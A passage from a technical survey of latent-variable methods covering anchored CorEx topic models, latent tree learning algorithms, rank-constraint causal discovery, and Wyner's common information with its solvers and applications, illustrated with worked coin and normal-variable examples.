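With β above 1, the objective is no longer a lower bound on total correlation. Anchoring X1 of the two coins with β = 2 gives a copy of X1 a score of 1.531 and the hidden fair coin a score of 1.233, although the coins share only 0.531 bits. Without the anchor, the two latents score the same. Strong anchoring thus pulls a topic towards a copy of the anchor word, even if that word doesn't represent a broader theme.

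The experiments used 18,943 disaster relief articles, 1,237 hospital discharge summaries and the newsgroup posts. The anchors for each document label were the five words with the most mutual information with it. On the articles and the posts, anchoring all topics weakly (β = 2) grouped documents by label better than unanchored CorEx and left topic coherence unchanged. On the disaster articles, the anchored topics were less coherent than those of two versions of latent Dirichlet allocation that also accept guidance.

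Anchoring one condition at a time in the medical summaries raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for predicting that condition by about 0.1 on average. Results for disaster types were mixed. The anchor words came from the same kind of labels that the tests scored, so a user who picks words by intuition may gain less.

One can also anchor a word to several topics to separate its uses. In 869,091 tweets about the 2014 protests in Ferguson, Missouri, the researchers anchored "protest" to five topics and "riot" to five others. The protest topics included solidarity marches and the National Guard, while the riot topics included looting and police riot gear.

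### Limits of the different versions

| Version | Observables | Several latents per observable? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CorEx | Discrete | No | Later versions do everything it does |
| General version, built for biology | Discrete or continuous, with gaps | Yes | Fast only up to thousands of variables |
| Linear sieve | Continuous | Yes | Numerical instability after many steps |
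| Linear CorEx | Continuous | Yes, with a penalty | Detects only linear relations |
| Topic version | Yes/no | Only anchor words | Ignores how often a word occurs |

The general version allows continuous observables by assuming that each is normally distributed at each value of a latent. Its latents are still discrete, so they fit continuous traits such as extraversion poorly. The linear versions have continuous latents but would miss the dependence in the XOR triple, because every pair of coins is uncorrelated.

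Users must choose the number of latents m and, for discrete latents, the number of values k. They can compare choices using the lower bound, which is higher for better representations. The bound holds for the true distribution, but an estimate from a few samples can exceed TC(X) because a larger representation also fits chance patterns. Scoring the representation on new data avoids this. For linear CorEx, Ver Steeg, Moyer and colleagues suggest increasing m until the likelihood stops improving, because the method can learn to ignore unneeded latents.

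No version of CorEx is guaranteed to find a global optimum. The sieve usually runs each search from ten random starts, but it is greedy and never revises earlier choices, which its developers name as a possible limitation. Linear CorEx unexpectedly did worse on strong, nearly noiseless correlations than on weak ones. Its developers suspected sharp local minima, so they now start by adding noise that shrinks every correlation to 64% of its value, then reduce the noise in stages.

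### Brain connectivity

Neuroscientists often describe how brain regions work together by correlating their activity in pairs. In *Functional Connectome of the Human Brain with Total Correlation*, Li, Ver Steeg and colleagues (2022) used CorEx to look for larger groups of regions. Their data were functional MRI scans, which track blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity, from people at rest. They divided the brain into 116 regions and averaged each region's signal over all subjects.

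A CorEx model fitted to data from healthy people in the Human Connectome Project had layers of 10, 5 and 1 latents. One latent grouped regions of the cerebellum, and another linked frontal regions with the temporal lobe. Neighbouring regions tended to be grouped together, although CorEx had no information about their location.

The second data set covered adults with a childhood diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, 62 of whom used cannabis and 64 of whom did not. In a model with layers of 20, 3 and 1 latents, the users' network had fewer connections overall, and the main differences were between frontoparietal and motor regions. Agreement between the two groups' clusterings, measured by purity (the share of regions that fall in the best-matching cluster), was 0.85 ± 0.23.

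They propose such networks as biomarkers but acknowledge that they studied one small data set and ignored variation within subjects. Averaging over subjects also cancels much of the signal, because people at rest have no shared task to synchronize their brain activity. It leaves only one network per group, so the results cannot show whether an individual scan would reveal cannabis use.

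## Learning latent trees from the dependence among observables

CorEx can arrange latents in layers without assuming how the data were generated. An older line of work assumes the data come from a tree of hidden variables and tries to recover that tree. Biologists face the same problem when they reconstruct the family tree of living species from DNA, since extinct ancestors left no sequences to compare.

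In a **latent tree**, the observables are the leaves, the inner nodes are hidden variables, and exactly one path joins any two nodes. Each node is independent of all the others given its neighbours, so the observables are exactly independent given the hidden nodes. Some methods also allow observables at inner nodes.

### Why pairs of observables are enough

Suppose X1 and X2 share a hidden parent Λ1, X3 and X4 share a hidden parent Λ2, and an edge joins Λ1 and Λ2. All six variables are normally distributed. The correlation is 0.8 between each leaf and its parent, and 0.5 between the two parents.

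In a tree of this kind, the correlation between two nodes is the product of the correlations along the path between them. The correlation is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 between siblings and 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32 between leaves with different parents. The total correlation of the four leaves is 0.879 bits. Conditioning on Λ1 alone reduces it to 0.285 bits, all between X3 and X4, and conditioning on both hidden nodes reduces it to zero.

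A researcher who sees only the leaves can find the grouping by multiplying correlations. There are three ways to split four leaves into two pairs:

| Split | Product of the two correlations |
|---|---|
| X1 with X2, X3 with X4 | 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.4096 |
| X1 with X3, X2 with X4 | 0.32 × 0.32 = 0.1024 |
| X1 with X4, X2 with X3 | 0.32 × 0.32 = 0.1024 |

The true split has the largest product, because each of the other two products includes the correlation between Λ1 and Λ2 twice. The ratio 0.1024/0.4096 = 0.25 is therefore the square of that correlation. If the hidden nodes were the same variable, all three products would be equal, which is the condition that Spearman's followers tested.

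Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. Choi, Tan and colleagues (2010), in *Learning Latent Tree Graphical Models*, define the **information distance** between two normal variables as

d = −log |correlation|

so that distances add up along paths. With natural logarithms, siblings in the example are 0.446 apart and leaves of different parents are 1.139 apart. For discrete variables with the same number of values, the corresponding distance is

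d = −log( |det J| / √(det Mi × det Mj) )

where J is the table of joint probabilities, and Mi and Mj are diagonal matrices of the single variables' probabilities. For the two coins that agree 90% of the time, det J = 0.2 and det Mi = det Mj = 0.25, so d = −log 0.8 = 0.223.

### Hidden nodes that leave no trace

No amount of data on the observables can reveal a hidden node with fewer than three neighbours. If it has one neighbour, deleting it leaves the distribution of the observables unchanged. If it has two, so does replacing it with a direct edge between them whose length is the sum of the two distances. In the four-leaf tree, removing X4 leaves Λ2 with two neighbours, Λ1 and X3. The three remaining leaves then fit a tree with one hidden node, whose correlation with X3 is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

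The two coins are another case. A hidden coin between them has two neighbours, and the data determine only the sum of its distances to them, 0.223. Splitting this sum evenly gives the hidden coin that each coin copies with a 5.3% error rate, and putting the hidden coin at distance zero from X1 makes it a copy of X1. The latents that tied under CorEx are all different splits of this sum. A third coin that also depends on the hidden one would remove the ambiguity.

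Choi and colleagues, following Judea Pearl, give conditions under which the tree is unique. Every hidden node must have at least three neighbours, and no edge may join two variables that are independent or that determine each other. All variables must have the same number of values. Without this last condition, a single hidden node could be a full copy of the observables. When the conditions hold, the pairwise distributions determine the tree. For normal and for yes/no variables, the full distribution of the observables also determines the tree's parameters, up to relabelling. Even the full distribution does not determine the causal direction of the edges.

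Pairwise distributions cannot reveal dependence that appears only among three or more variables. In the XOR triple, for example, every pairwise correlation is zero, so every distance is infinite.

### Recursive grouping

Choi and colleagues identify siblings by computing the difference in distances d(i,k) − d(j,k) for leaves i and j and every other observable k. If i and j have the same parent, both paths to k pass through it, so the shared part cancels and the difference is the same for every k. In the example, X1 and X2 are equally far from X3 and from X4, so the difference is 0 in both cases. For X1 and X3, the difference is −0.693 when k is X2 and +0.693 when k is X4, so they are not siblings.

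Their first algorithm, recursive grouping, builds the tree from the leaves up:

1. Compute the differences for all triples of nodes and sort the nodes into families.
2. Add a hidden parent to every family that has no observed parent.
3. Compute the distance from each new parent to the other nodes. Half the sum of d(i,j) and the constant difference gives the distance from i to its parent, and the rest follow by subtraction.
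4. Replace each family by its parent and repeat until at most two nodes remain. If there are two, join them.

In the example, each leaf is 0.446/2 = 0.223 from its parent, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.8. The two parents are 1.139 − 2 × 0.223 = 0.693 apart, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

Recursive grouping recovers every tree that meets the conditions if the distances are exact. For m observables, its running time grows as m³ times the length of the longest path. The worst case is m⁴, which occurs for a chain of hidden nodes with one observable attached to each, as in a hidden Markov model.

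A second algorithm, CLGrouping, starts with the Chow–Liu tree, which joins the observables without hidden nodes and maximizes the total mutual information along its edges. In the example, X1–X2–X3–X4 is such a tree, and its three edges account for 0.838 of the 0.879 bits. The algorithm then applies recursive grouping to each inner node and its neighbours. Grouping X2 with its neighbours X1 and X3 inserts Λ1. X3 then has neighbours Λ1 and X4, and grouping these three nodes inserts Λ2, which completes the tree.

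Working in small neighbourhoods saves time and avoids long distances, which are hard to estimate. With 400 samples, the standard error of an estimated distance is about 0.05 when the correlation is 0.64, but about 1 when it is 0.05. *Unsupervised learning of transcriptional regulatory networks via latent tree graphical models* (2016), which applies CLGrouping to genes, adds that errors accumulate when recursive grouping merges the results of many sibling tests.

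Both algorithms need a number of samples that grows only with log m, provided that every hidden node is within a fixed number of steps of some observable. For long chains, even a number of samples that grows as a power of m is not enough for neighbor-joining, the most popular method for building family trees of species.

### Experiments with known trees, stocks and words

Choi and colleagues tested the algorithms on three trees of normally distributed variables, each with about 80 observables and edge correlations drawn at random between 0.2 and 0.8. For a tree with only two hidden nodes, recursive grouping found the exact structure in all 200 runs with 1,000 samples. For a hidden Markov model with 78 hidden nodes, CLGrouping was much more accurate than recursive grouping and took 0.1 seconds on average, compared with 10. The third tree, which had two layers of hidden nodes, was hard for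 every method.

Real data need not come from a tree. On 18 years of monthly returns for 84 large US companies, CLGrouping with neighbor-joining as its local step gave the best result. It added 29 hidden nodes and raised the log-likelihood from −13,321 for the Chow–Liu tree to −11,990. Many of the hidden nodes corresponded to industries, such as telecommunications. Plain recursive grouping had a log-likelihood of −14,042, worse than the Chow–Liu tree, which has no hidden nodes.

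The other data set recorded which of 100 words appeared in each of 16,242 newsgroup posts. When fitted and scored on the same posts, a latent class model with a single 16-valued latent variable had the best score. When fitted on half the posts and tested on the rest, it scored −116,884, while CLGrouping with neighbor-joining did better, at −116,036, using 80 hidden nodes. A version of CLGrouping that adds hidden nodes only while they improve a penalized score used 27. It did worse than the latent class model, at −117,652, but its hidden nodes were easier to interpret as topics such as sport, medicine and computing.

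### Searching for the tree with the best score

Zhang (2004), in *Hierarchical Latent Class Models for Cluster Analysis*, proposed latent trees for data that violate local independence, meaning that the observed variables remain dependent within each latent class. The name "latent tree model" dates from 2008, according to *Latent Tree Analysis* (2016).

Zhang's method searches for the tree with the best score instead of computing distances. Most such searches use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

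BIC = log-likelihood − (number of parameters / 2) × log(number of samples)

The search changes the current tree by one small step at a time, such as adding a hidden node or moving an edge, and keeps changes that raise the score. Unlike CLGrouping, it can give each latent its own number of values. The search is slow because every candidate tree has hidden variables, so scoring each one properly requires a separate run of EM.

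*Efficient learning of hierarchical latent class models* (2004) reduces this computation with a form of EM that can compare models with different hidden variables. It also ranks changes by the gain in BIC per unit of added complexity, which keeps the search from jumping to a large model too early. Choi and colleagues still found that a 2008 program from this line of work had not finished on the 100 newsgroup words after several days. They point out that the search is not guaranteed to find the true tree, however many samples it has.

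BIC can penalize a model for more parameters than it effectively has. For two yes/no variables, it penalizes the two-class model for five parameters, although the effective number is three. Zhang and Kocka (2004), in *Effective Dimensions of Hierarchical Latent Class Models*, prove a theorem that makes the effective number computable for large trees. They report that ordinary BIC works reasonably well in practice, although using the effective number sometimes leads to a better choice of model.

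### Quartet tests with a margin of error

A quartet test compares the three products for four leaves. *A Survey on Latent Tree Models and Applications* (2014) traces its first use for latent tree models to Chen and Zhang (2006). One can build a tree by combining the results of many quartet tests, but estimated quartets often contradict each other, and finding the tree that agrees with the most of them is NP-hard.

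Anandkumar, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2011), in *Spectral Methods for Learning Multivariate Latent Tree Structure*, address this problem with a test that can return no answer. They also extend it to nodes that are vectors, such as a block of measurements from one sensor, by replacing the single correlation with the product of the k largest singular values of the matrix of average products E[Xi Xjᵀ], where k is the dimension of the hidden nodes. The test lowers the estimates for one split by a margin Δ, raises those for a competing split by the same margin, and returns the first split only if its product is still larger.

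With the exact correlations of the four-leaf tree, the test gives the right answer whenever 0.64 − Δ exceeds 0.32 + Δ, which holds for any margin Δ below 0.16. If the two hidden nodes had a correlation of 0.95 instead of 0.5, the correlation across pairs would be 0.608 and the margin would have to be below 0.016. Because this margin is ten times smaller, the test would need about a hundred times as many samples.

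The tree-building procedure uses the tests only to rule out merges. It starts with the most strongly correlated pairs and joins two nodes unless a quartet test shows that one of them should first join another node. The number of samples that guarantees success grows only logarithmically with the number of observed variables and does not depend explicitly on their dimension. This guarantee is very conservative. For four coins with the correlations of the example, the formula gives about 700,000 samples for 95% confidence, but with 400 samples the standard error of each correlation is below 0.05.

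### Beyond trees: the rank of a covariance matrix

Trees are too simple if several hidden variables influence the same observables. Suppose every question on a test draws on both verbal and mathematical ability, in different proportions. A tree with one-dimensional hidden nodes cannot describe this, but we can still determine the number of abilities from the covariances.

The quartet test already contains the idea. In the four-leaf tree, the covariances of X1 and X2 with X3 and X4 form a table whose four entries are all 0.32. Its determinant is zero, so its rank is 1, and one hidden node (either Λ1 or Λ2) is enough to separate the two groups. The covariances of X1 and X3 with X2 and X4 are

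| | X2 | X4 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| X3 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

with determinant 0.3072 and rank 2, and separating these groups takes both hidden nodes. For the test of two abilities, the covariances between any three questions and any other three form a 3 × 3 table of rank 2.

Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints*, use this relation to find graphs in which latents cause other latents and several paths can join two variables. They assume linear relations with independent noise and measurements only at the bottom of the hierarchy. Their search has three phases:

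1. Look for groups of observables whose covariances with all the others have unexpectedly low rank. Give a group with rank k a set of k latent parents, then treat those parents as variables and continue upwards.
2. Repair wrong groups. A greedy search can put three observables under two shared latents when each in fact belongs to a different latent, because it has not yet found those latents' other children. The algorithm dissolves each group in turn and searches again among its children, siblings and grandparents.
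3. Test which latents have direct edges between them and, where possible, which way the edges point.

The guarantee requires each set of k latents to have at least k + 1 children with no parents outside the set, and k + 1 further neighbours. A single latent needs four neighbours, one more than in a latent tree. Both hidden nodes of the four-leaf example have only three, so the guarantee does not cover them, even though the rank test pairs their leaves correctly. With unlimited data, the method finds the graph up to changes that leave every rank the same. For example, it cannot determine whether one member of a set of latents lacks an edge to one of the set's children.

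In simulations of such hierarchies with normal noise, the method recovered 70% of the groups of observables from 2,000 samples and 86% from 10,000. A competitor that needs non-normal noise recovered 35% and 44%, respectively. CLGrouping recovered none, and even on true trees it recovered only 13% with 10,000 samples. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a strict measure, which counts a group as wrong if one observable is misplaced. The data may also have put CLGrouping at a disadvantage. With coefficients of up to 5, many observables are nearly copies of their parents, and CLGrouping can then mistake an observable for the hidden node. Huang and colleagues did not test the method on real data.

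The assumptions can fail because the rank is low by accident. If X1 has loadings of 0.5 and 0.4 on two independent latents and X2 has loadings of 0.4 and −0.5, their covariance is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, and they appear unconnected. Exact cancellation is very unlikely, but with limited data a near-cancellation looks the same. The assumptions also fail when some cases are left out because of their values, as with test scores from admitted students only, since such data no longer follow the linear model. *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2025) derives generalized rank constraints that still hold for such data and shows that they identify a one-factor model.

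Covariances also miss information when relations are nonlinear or variables are discrete. For discrete latents, *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes methods that instead use the rank of the full multi-way probability table. For nonlinear models, *Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models* (2026) proposes a rank condition on a matrix of second derivatives. *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* (2026) replaces long sequences of rank tests with a search for the best-scoring graph. The search can use continuous optimization for some classes of graph, but not for the hierarchies of Huang and colleagues, because the conditions on those hierarchies do not translate easily into inequalities.

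### Exact independence or the least dependence

Latent tree methods search for hidden variables that leave no dependence among the observables, while CorEx searches for those that leave the least. The two goals agree when the data come from a tree, and Ver Steeg and Galstyan relied on this when they tested CorEx on synthetic trees. The results can differ if the data depart even slightly from a tree.

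Suppose four test items each load 0.8 on a single trait, so that every correlation is 0.64, but X1 and X2 are about the same reading passage, which raises their correlation to 0.74. The quartet products are 0.74 × 0.64 = 0.474 for the split that pairs X1 with X2 and 0.410 for the other two splits. A tree method therefore returns two hidden nodes with a correlation of 0.93. The tree fits perfectly, each hidden node has three neighbours, and one cannot tell from the data that the second trait does not exist.

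A method that minimizes TC(X|Λ) with a single continuous latent can do at least as well as the true trait, which leaves 0.058 of the 1.568 bits of total correlation unexplained. The user gets one latent and a small residual, and can decide whether 0.058 bits matter.

Collecting more data does not resolve this difference. With 100 samples, a test of exact independence would often miss the extra correlation of 0.1 between X1 and X2, and the researcher would keep one trait. With 10,000, the test would almost certainly detect it, and the researcher would add the second hidden node, even though the 0.058 bits are unchanged.

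## Wyner's common information and how it is computed

Latent tree methods insist on exact independence and add hidden variables until they reach it. In 1975 the information theorist Aaron Wyner asked how much a latent has to record about the data to achieve exact independence. His **common information** is the smallest such amount:

C(X1;X2) = min I(X;Λ) over all Λ with TC(X|Λ) = 0

For the two coins that agree 90% of the time, many latents qualify, ranging from a copy of X1 to the hidden fair coin that disagrees equally often with both. CorEx scores them all equally, but they carry different amounts of information:

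| Disagreement with X1 | Disagreement with X2 | I(X;Λ), bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (copy of X1) | 10% | 1 |
| 2% | 8.3% | 0.914 |
| 5.28% | 5.28% | 0.873 |

Wyner proved that the even split is the best of all latents, including those that are not fair coins. For two fair coins that disagree with probability p, the best disagreement rate a and the common information are

a = ½ (1 − √(1 − 2p)) and C = 1 + h(p) − 2h(a)

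where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. With p = 0.1, C = 1 + 0.469 − 0.596 = 0.873 bits.

The coins share only 0.531 bits, so the latent has to carry 0.342 bits more than their mutual information. The extra bits are redundancy error. For any latent with zero mediation error on two observables,

I(X;Λ) = I(X1;X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2)

The last two terms are the stochastic redundancy errors, so Wyner's latent has the smallest total stochastic redundancy error of all latents that remove the dependence completely. For the hidden coin, each error is 0.171 bits.

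### What each observable can compute alone

Two years before Wyner, Peter Gács and János Körner had defined common information more strictly. They looked for the latent with the highest entropy that X1 alone determines and X2 alone determines:

K(X1;X2) = max H(Λ) over all Λ with H(Λ|X1) = H(Λ|X2) = 0

Gács and Körner thus require zero deterministic redundancy error, while Wyner requires zero mediation error. Karakasis and Saad illustrate Gács and Körner's stricter definition with two camera systems from different manufacturers that label objects at a road junction. One system's "car" covers the other's "sedan" and "SUV". The finest labels that both systems can always compute from their own output and agree on are light vehicle, heavy vehicle and person.

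For the two coins, K is zero. Suppose a function of X1 always equals a function of X2. Every combination of heads and tails can occur, so each value of one function must equal both values of the other, and both functions are constant. Coins that always agree have K = 1 bit, but if they disagree even 0.1% of the time, K is 0, while C is still 0.999 bits.

Hans Witsenhausen showed that, under mild conditions, K is positive exactly when some function of X1 and some function of X2 correlate perfectly. If X1 and X2 are jointly normal, no functions of them correlate more strongly than the variables themselves, so K is zero whenever their correlation is below 1 in absolute value.

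The three quantities always have the same order:

K(X1;X2) ≤ I(X1;X2) ≤ C(X1;X2)

For the two coins, the three quantities are 0, 0.531 and 0.873 bits. They are equal only if X1 and X2 have a common part and are independent given that part. For example, all three are 1 bit when X1 = (A, B) and X2 = (A, C), where A, B and C are independent fair coins.

### What the number means for coding

Robert Gray and Wyner interpreted C in terms of transmission rates. A sender observes a long sequence of coin pairs. One receiver needs every value of X1 and the other needs every value of X2. The sender has a shared link that reaches both receivers and a private link to each.

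The total rate cannot be below the joint entropy, 1.469 bits per pair. Sending everything over the shared link achieves this minimum, but each receiver must then process 1.469 bits to recover a coin with 1 bit of entropy. The sender can instead describe Wyner's latent on the shared link, at 0.873 bits per pair, and send the remaining information about each coin, H(Xi|Λ) = 0.298 bits, on its private link. The total is still 1.469 bits, but each receiver processes only 1.171. Wyner proved that C is the lowest shared rate at which the total can stay at its minimum, so lowering the shared rate to the mutual information, 0.531 bits, would raise the total.

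In Wyner's other interpretation, two machines must together produce such pairs without communicating. Each has its own source of randomness, and both read the same random string. C is the length of the shortest shared string, in bits per pair, that lets them approximate the distribution as closely as desired over a long run.

### Two normal variables with correlation 0.8

The mutual information of a normal pair with correlation ρ is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), which is 0.737 bits for ρ = 0.8. A normally distributed trait with loadings a1 and a2 makes the pair independent if a1 × a2 = 0.8, as in the one-factor model. Loadings of 0.95 and 0.842 give a trait that carries 1.833 bits. Two equal loadings of √0.8 = 0.894 give the minimum, which Xu, Liu and Chen derived:

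C = ½ log₂[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)] = ½ log₂ 9 = 1.585 bits

A copy of X1 would carry infinitely many bits, because it records a real number exactly. For a positively correlated normal pair, C exceeds the mutual information by log₂(1 + ρ), which is always less than 1 bit and is 0.848 bits here.

In the coding interpretation, no finite rate lets a receiver reconstruct real numbers perfectly, so Xu, Liu and Chen allow each receiver a small error. For this pair, the smallest shared rate at the minimum total rate stays at 1.585 bits for any mean squared error up to 1 − ρ = 0.2.

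If X1 and X2 are vectors, such as a student's reading scores and arithmetic scores, canonical correlation analysis reduces the problem to separate pairs. Harold Hotelling introduced this method in 1936. It finds the weighted sums of the two sets that correlate most strongly, then the next such pair, and so on. For normal vectors, the common information is the sum of the formula above over these canonical correlations. For example, canonical correlations of 0.8 and 0.5 give common information of 1.585 + 0.792 = 2.377 bits, while the mutual information is 0.944 bits.

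### Exact and relaxed versions

Wyner's machines only have to imitate the distribution approximately, over a long run of pairs. Kumar, Li and Abbas El Gamal require them to reproduce it exactly, and measure the shared string by its average length when the machines produce one pair at a time. The result is the **exact common information**. It lies at most one bit above the common entropy, which is the least H(Λ) of any latent with zero mediation error. For the two coins, the five quantities are:

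| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| Gács–Körner common information | 0 |
| Mutual information | 0.531 |
| Wyner's common information | 0.873 |
| Common entropy | 0.991 |
| Exact common information | 1 |

The "both heads" latent, with a little noise added, attains the common entropy. The exact common information is one bit because a string that can take two values needs at least one binary digit.

Sula and Gastpar introduced a relaxed version that allows a little dependence to remain. In it, Λ carries as little information as possible subject to I(X1;X2|Λ) ≤ ε. With more than two observables, the bound applies to TC(X|Λ), so ε limits the mediation error. *Efficient Solvers for Wyner Common Information with Application to Multi-Modal Clustering* (Huang and El Gamal, 2024) reviews this work and reports that the relaxed problem has a known solution for normal variables. For the normal pair above,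 allowing 0.05 bits of dependence, about 3% of C, reduces the information a trait with equal loadings must carry by 24%, from 1.585 bits to 1.203.

### More than two observables

Liu, Xu and Chen extended Wyner's definition to any number of observables by requiring all of them to be independent given Λ. Adding an observable therefore never lowers the common information. For example, suppose three people each hold a different two of three coins, so that each pair of people has one coin in common. Any two people have 1 bit of common information, but the three together have 3 bits, even though no coin is common to all three. For normal variables with pairwise correlations of 0.8, C rises from 1.585 bits for two variables to 1.850 for three and 2.679 for ten.

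Unlike Wyner's common information, Gács and Körner's never increases when an observable is added, because each new observable must also determine the latent. Tandon, Sankar and Poor defined a quantity that behaves the same way but allows noise. They maximize I(X;Λ) over latents with zero stochastic redundancy error, meaning that the latent is independent of the other observables given any single one. Their quantity is at most the mutual information of the least dependent pair of observables, while Wyner's is at least that of the most dependent pair.

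In the earlier example of three coins that each copy a hidden coin with a 5.28% error rate, the hidden coin carries 0.953 bits about the three together. Any two of them have a common information of 0.873 bits, so the common information of all three lies between 0.873 and 0.953 bits.

### Why the search is hard

I(X;Λ) is a convex function of P(Λ|X), so it would be easy to minimize over a convex set, but the set of latents with zero mediation error is not convex. It contains a copy of X1 and a copy of X2. Averaging their conditional distributions gives a latent that copies one of the two coins, chosen by a fair toss. If this latent shows heads, the coins show two heads with probability 0.9 and each mixed outcome with probability 0.05, and two tails cannot occur. Independent coins with the same individual probabilities of heads would show two tails with probability 0.0025. The averaged latent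 therefore leaves 0.004 bits of dependence between the coins.

Moving in a straight line between solutions thus leaves the allowed set, and a search that stays inside the set can stop at a poor solution. Bruno and Vaccaro proved that the problem is NP-hard, so practical solvers relax one of the constraints and accept a local optimum.

### Two solvers for a known distribution

Huang and El Gamal's first solver, which they call bipartite, relaxes the independence. For two observables it minimizes

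I(X;Λ) + β I(X1;X2|Λ)

where a larger β puts more weight on removing the dependence. By the identity for the drop in total correlation, this amounts to minimizing I(X;Λ) − κ [I(X1;Λ) + I(X2;Λ)] with κ = β/(1 + β). Huang and El Gamal write the objective as one convex function minus another. At each step they replace the subtracted function with its tangent at the current solution. A convex function never lies below its tangent, so the replacement gives an upper bound on the objective, and the minimum of this bound has a closed form:

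P(λ|x) ∝ P(λ) × [P(λ|x1)/P(λ)]^κ × [P(λ|x2)/P(λ)]^κ

CorEx uses the same update with κ = 1, which makes the information that Λ carries free. A finite β puts a price on that information, so it separates the latents that CorEx cannot tell apart. On the two coins, starting from a latent that disagrees equally often with each, the update settles at:

| β | Disagreement with each coin | I(X;Λ), bits | Mediation error, bits |
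|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 or less | 50% (unrelated to the coins) | 0 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 8.8% | 0.671 | 0.064 |
| 9 | 5.5% | 0.852 | 0.001 |
| Limit of large β | 5.28% | 0.873 | 0 |

With a finite β, the solver stops slightly short of independence here, and the information value it returns is slightly below C. Users have to try several values of β and check how much dependence remains in each solution.

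With more observables, the bipartite solver penalizes the dependence between the two sides of every possible split into two groups. Ten observables have 511 such splits, and the table P(Λ|X) grows exponentially with the number of observables.

The second solver, which Huang and El Gamal call variational, avoids this growth by optimizing P(Λ) and P(Xi|Λ) directly, as in a latent class model. The observables are then independent given Λ by construction, but their joint distribution may differ from the true one, so the objective penalizes the KL divergence between the two. In practice the solver keeps all values of Λ equally probable and updates the probabilities for one observable at a time.

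Huang and El Gamal prove that both solvers converge, but only to stationary points, which need not be global optima. They recommend many random starts.

Two new solvers were compared with an earlier gradient-based solver by Sula and Gastpar on a problem with a hidden variable that takes eight equally likely values and two observables with 16 values each, independent given the hidden variable. Every solver was given the number of hidden values and run from 25 random starts at each of 20 penalty weights. In the easier version, each observed value can come from only one hidden value, so the common information is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Both new solvers found latents with about 3 bits of information and almost no leftover dependence, while the earlier solver did not. The new variational solver needed 256 parameters and the other two solvers needed 2,048. Both new solvers were also faster than the earlier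 one, by a factor of up to about 100.

In the harder version, 10% of the draws produce a value that normally indicates the neighbouring hidden value. The bipartite solver did better than the variational one and found a latent with about 2.6 bits, compared with 2.92 bits for the hidden variable. The latent is probably smaller because it leaves a little dependence, as with β = 9 on the coins. It is less likely that a smaller latent gives exact independence.

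### Clustering data recorded in several forms

Huang and El Gamal also adapted the solvers to data whose distribution is unknown. They applied them to clustering items that each come in several forms, such as one digit in two styles of handwriting. They treat the cluster as Λ, assuming that the forms are independent given the cluster. A neural network compresses each form into a short code and converts the code into a probability for each cluster. The update formula above then combines these probabilities into one prediction.

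They compared the results with five other neural methods on eight data sets, again with a known number of clusters, and averaged the accuracy over ten random seeds. Four of the data sets show the range:

| Data | Bipartite | Variational | Best of the five others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly embryo images with text terms | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Photos of objects, five sets of image features | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
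| Consumer videos | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Two collections of handwritten digits | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The paper describes the improvement as significant, and some of the five methods did far worse. The gain over the strongest competitor in each row is five percentage points on the embryo data and at most two on the others. The bipartite solver was also slow when there were many forms, taking 1,662 seconds to train on the photos, compared with 431 for the variational solver.

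These accuracies are weak evidence about common information, because the networks minimize a different loss. One of its terms is the divergence of the cluster probabilities from a uniform distribution, which corresponds to I(X;Λ). The others are reconstruction errors and a contrastive loss, which is lower when the code of one form identifies the matching code of another. Huang and El Gamal justify the contrastive loss as an upper bound on the mutual information between the codes, but minimizing it makes matching codes easier to recognize from each other. This strengthens the dependence between the codes, whereas in Wyner's problem I(X1;X2) is a fixed property of the data.

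### A variational autoencoder with shared and private codes

*Wyner VAE* (Ryu, Choi and colleagues, 2019) applies Wyner's idea to generating images. It starts from a problem that Paul Cuff studied in 2013. Alice has a photograph of a child and sends a description to Bob, who has to draw a plausible portrait of the same person as an adult. If they share no other randomness, the shortest description that lets Bob produce portraits with the right distribution has length C per photograph, averaged over many photographs.

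A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder turns each data point into a probability distribution over codes, and the decoder turns a code into a distribution over data. To generate new data, one draws a code from a simple distribution called the prior and decodes it.

The Wyner VAE has three codes for each pair of data points. The shared code Λ depends on both x1 and x2. A private code U holds what remains of x1 given Λ, and another private code V holds what remains of x2. One decoder reconstructs x1 from Λ and U, and another reconstructs x2 from Λ and V. Since the prior draws U and V independently, the pairs that the model generates are independent given Λ. Training minimizes

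D( encoder's joint distribution ‖ decoder's joint distribution ) + λ × average of D( Q(Λ|x) ‖ P(Λ) )

where Q(Λ|x) is the encoder's distribution of the shared code, P(Λ) is the prior, and λ is a penalty weight (unrelated to the values of Λ). The joint distributions cover the data and all three codes. The first term measures the misfit of the model, and the second is an upper bound on I(X;Λ). The penalty applies only to the shared code, so a detail that occurs in x1 alone is cheaper to store in U. A second training step fits an encoder that estimates Λ from one observable, which the model needs to generate x2 from x1.

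Ryu and colleagues first tested the model on pairs of 10-dimensional vectors that depend on each other only through a label with five values. They trained on 50,000 pairs and measured the negative log-likelihood of 10,000 new ones, where lower is better:

| Model | Pairs | One vector given the other |
|---|---|---|
| Wyner VAE, no penalty | 32.54 ± 0.11 | 16.16 ± 0.14 |
| Wyner VAE, penalty weight 0.05 | 32.64 ± 0.18 | 16.03 ± 0.07 |
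| VCCA-private | 32.77 ± 0.04 | 15.96 ± 0.04 |
| Joint VAE with a single code | 32.82 ± 0.14 | 32.80 ± 0.76 |

VCCA-private is an earlier model that also has shared and private codes, but each of its encoders takes only one observable as input. The penalty improved the conditional score by about one standard deviation, and VCCA-private scored slightly better still. Separating shared from private codes made a much larger difference, since the model with a single code scored twice as badly on the conditional task. A penalty weight of 0.1 already interfered with the fit.

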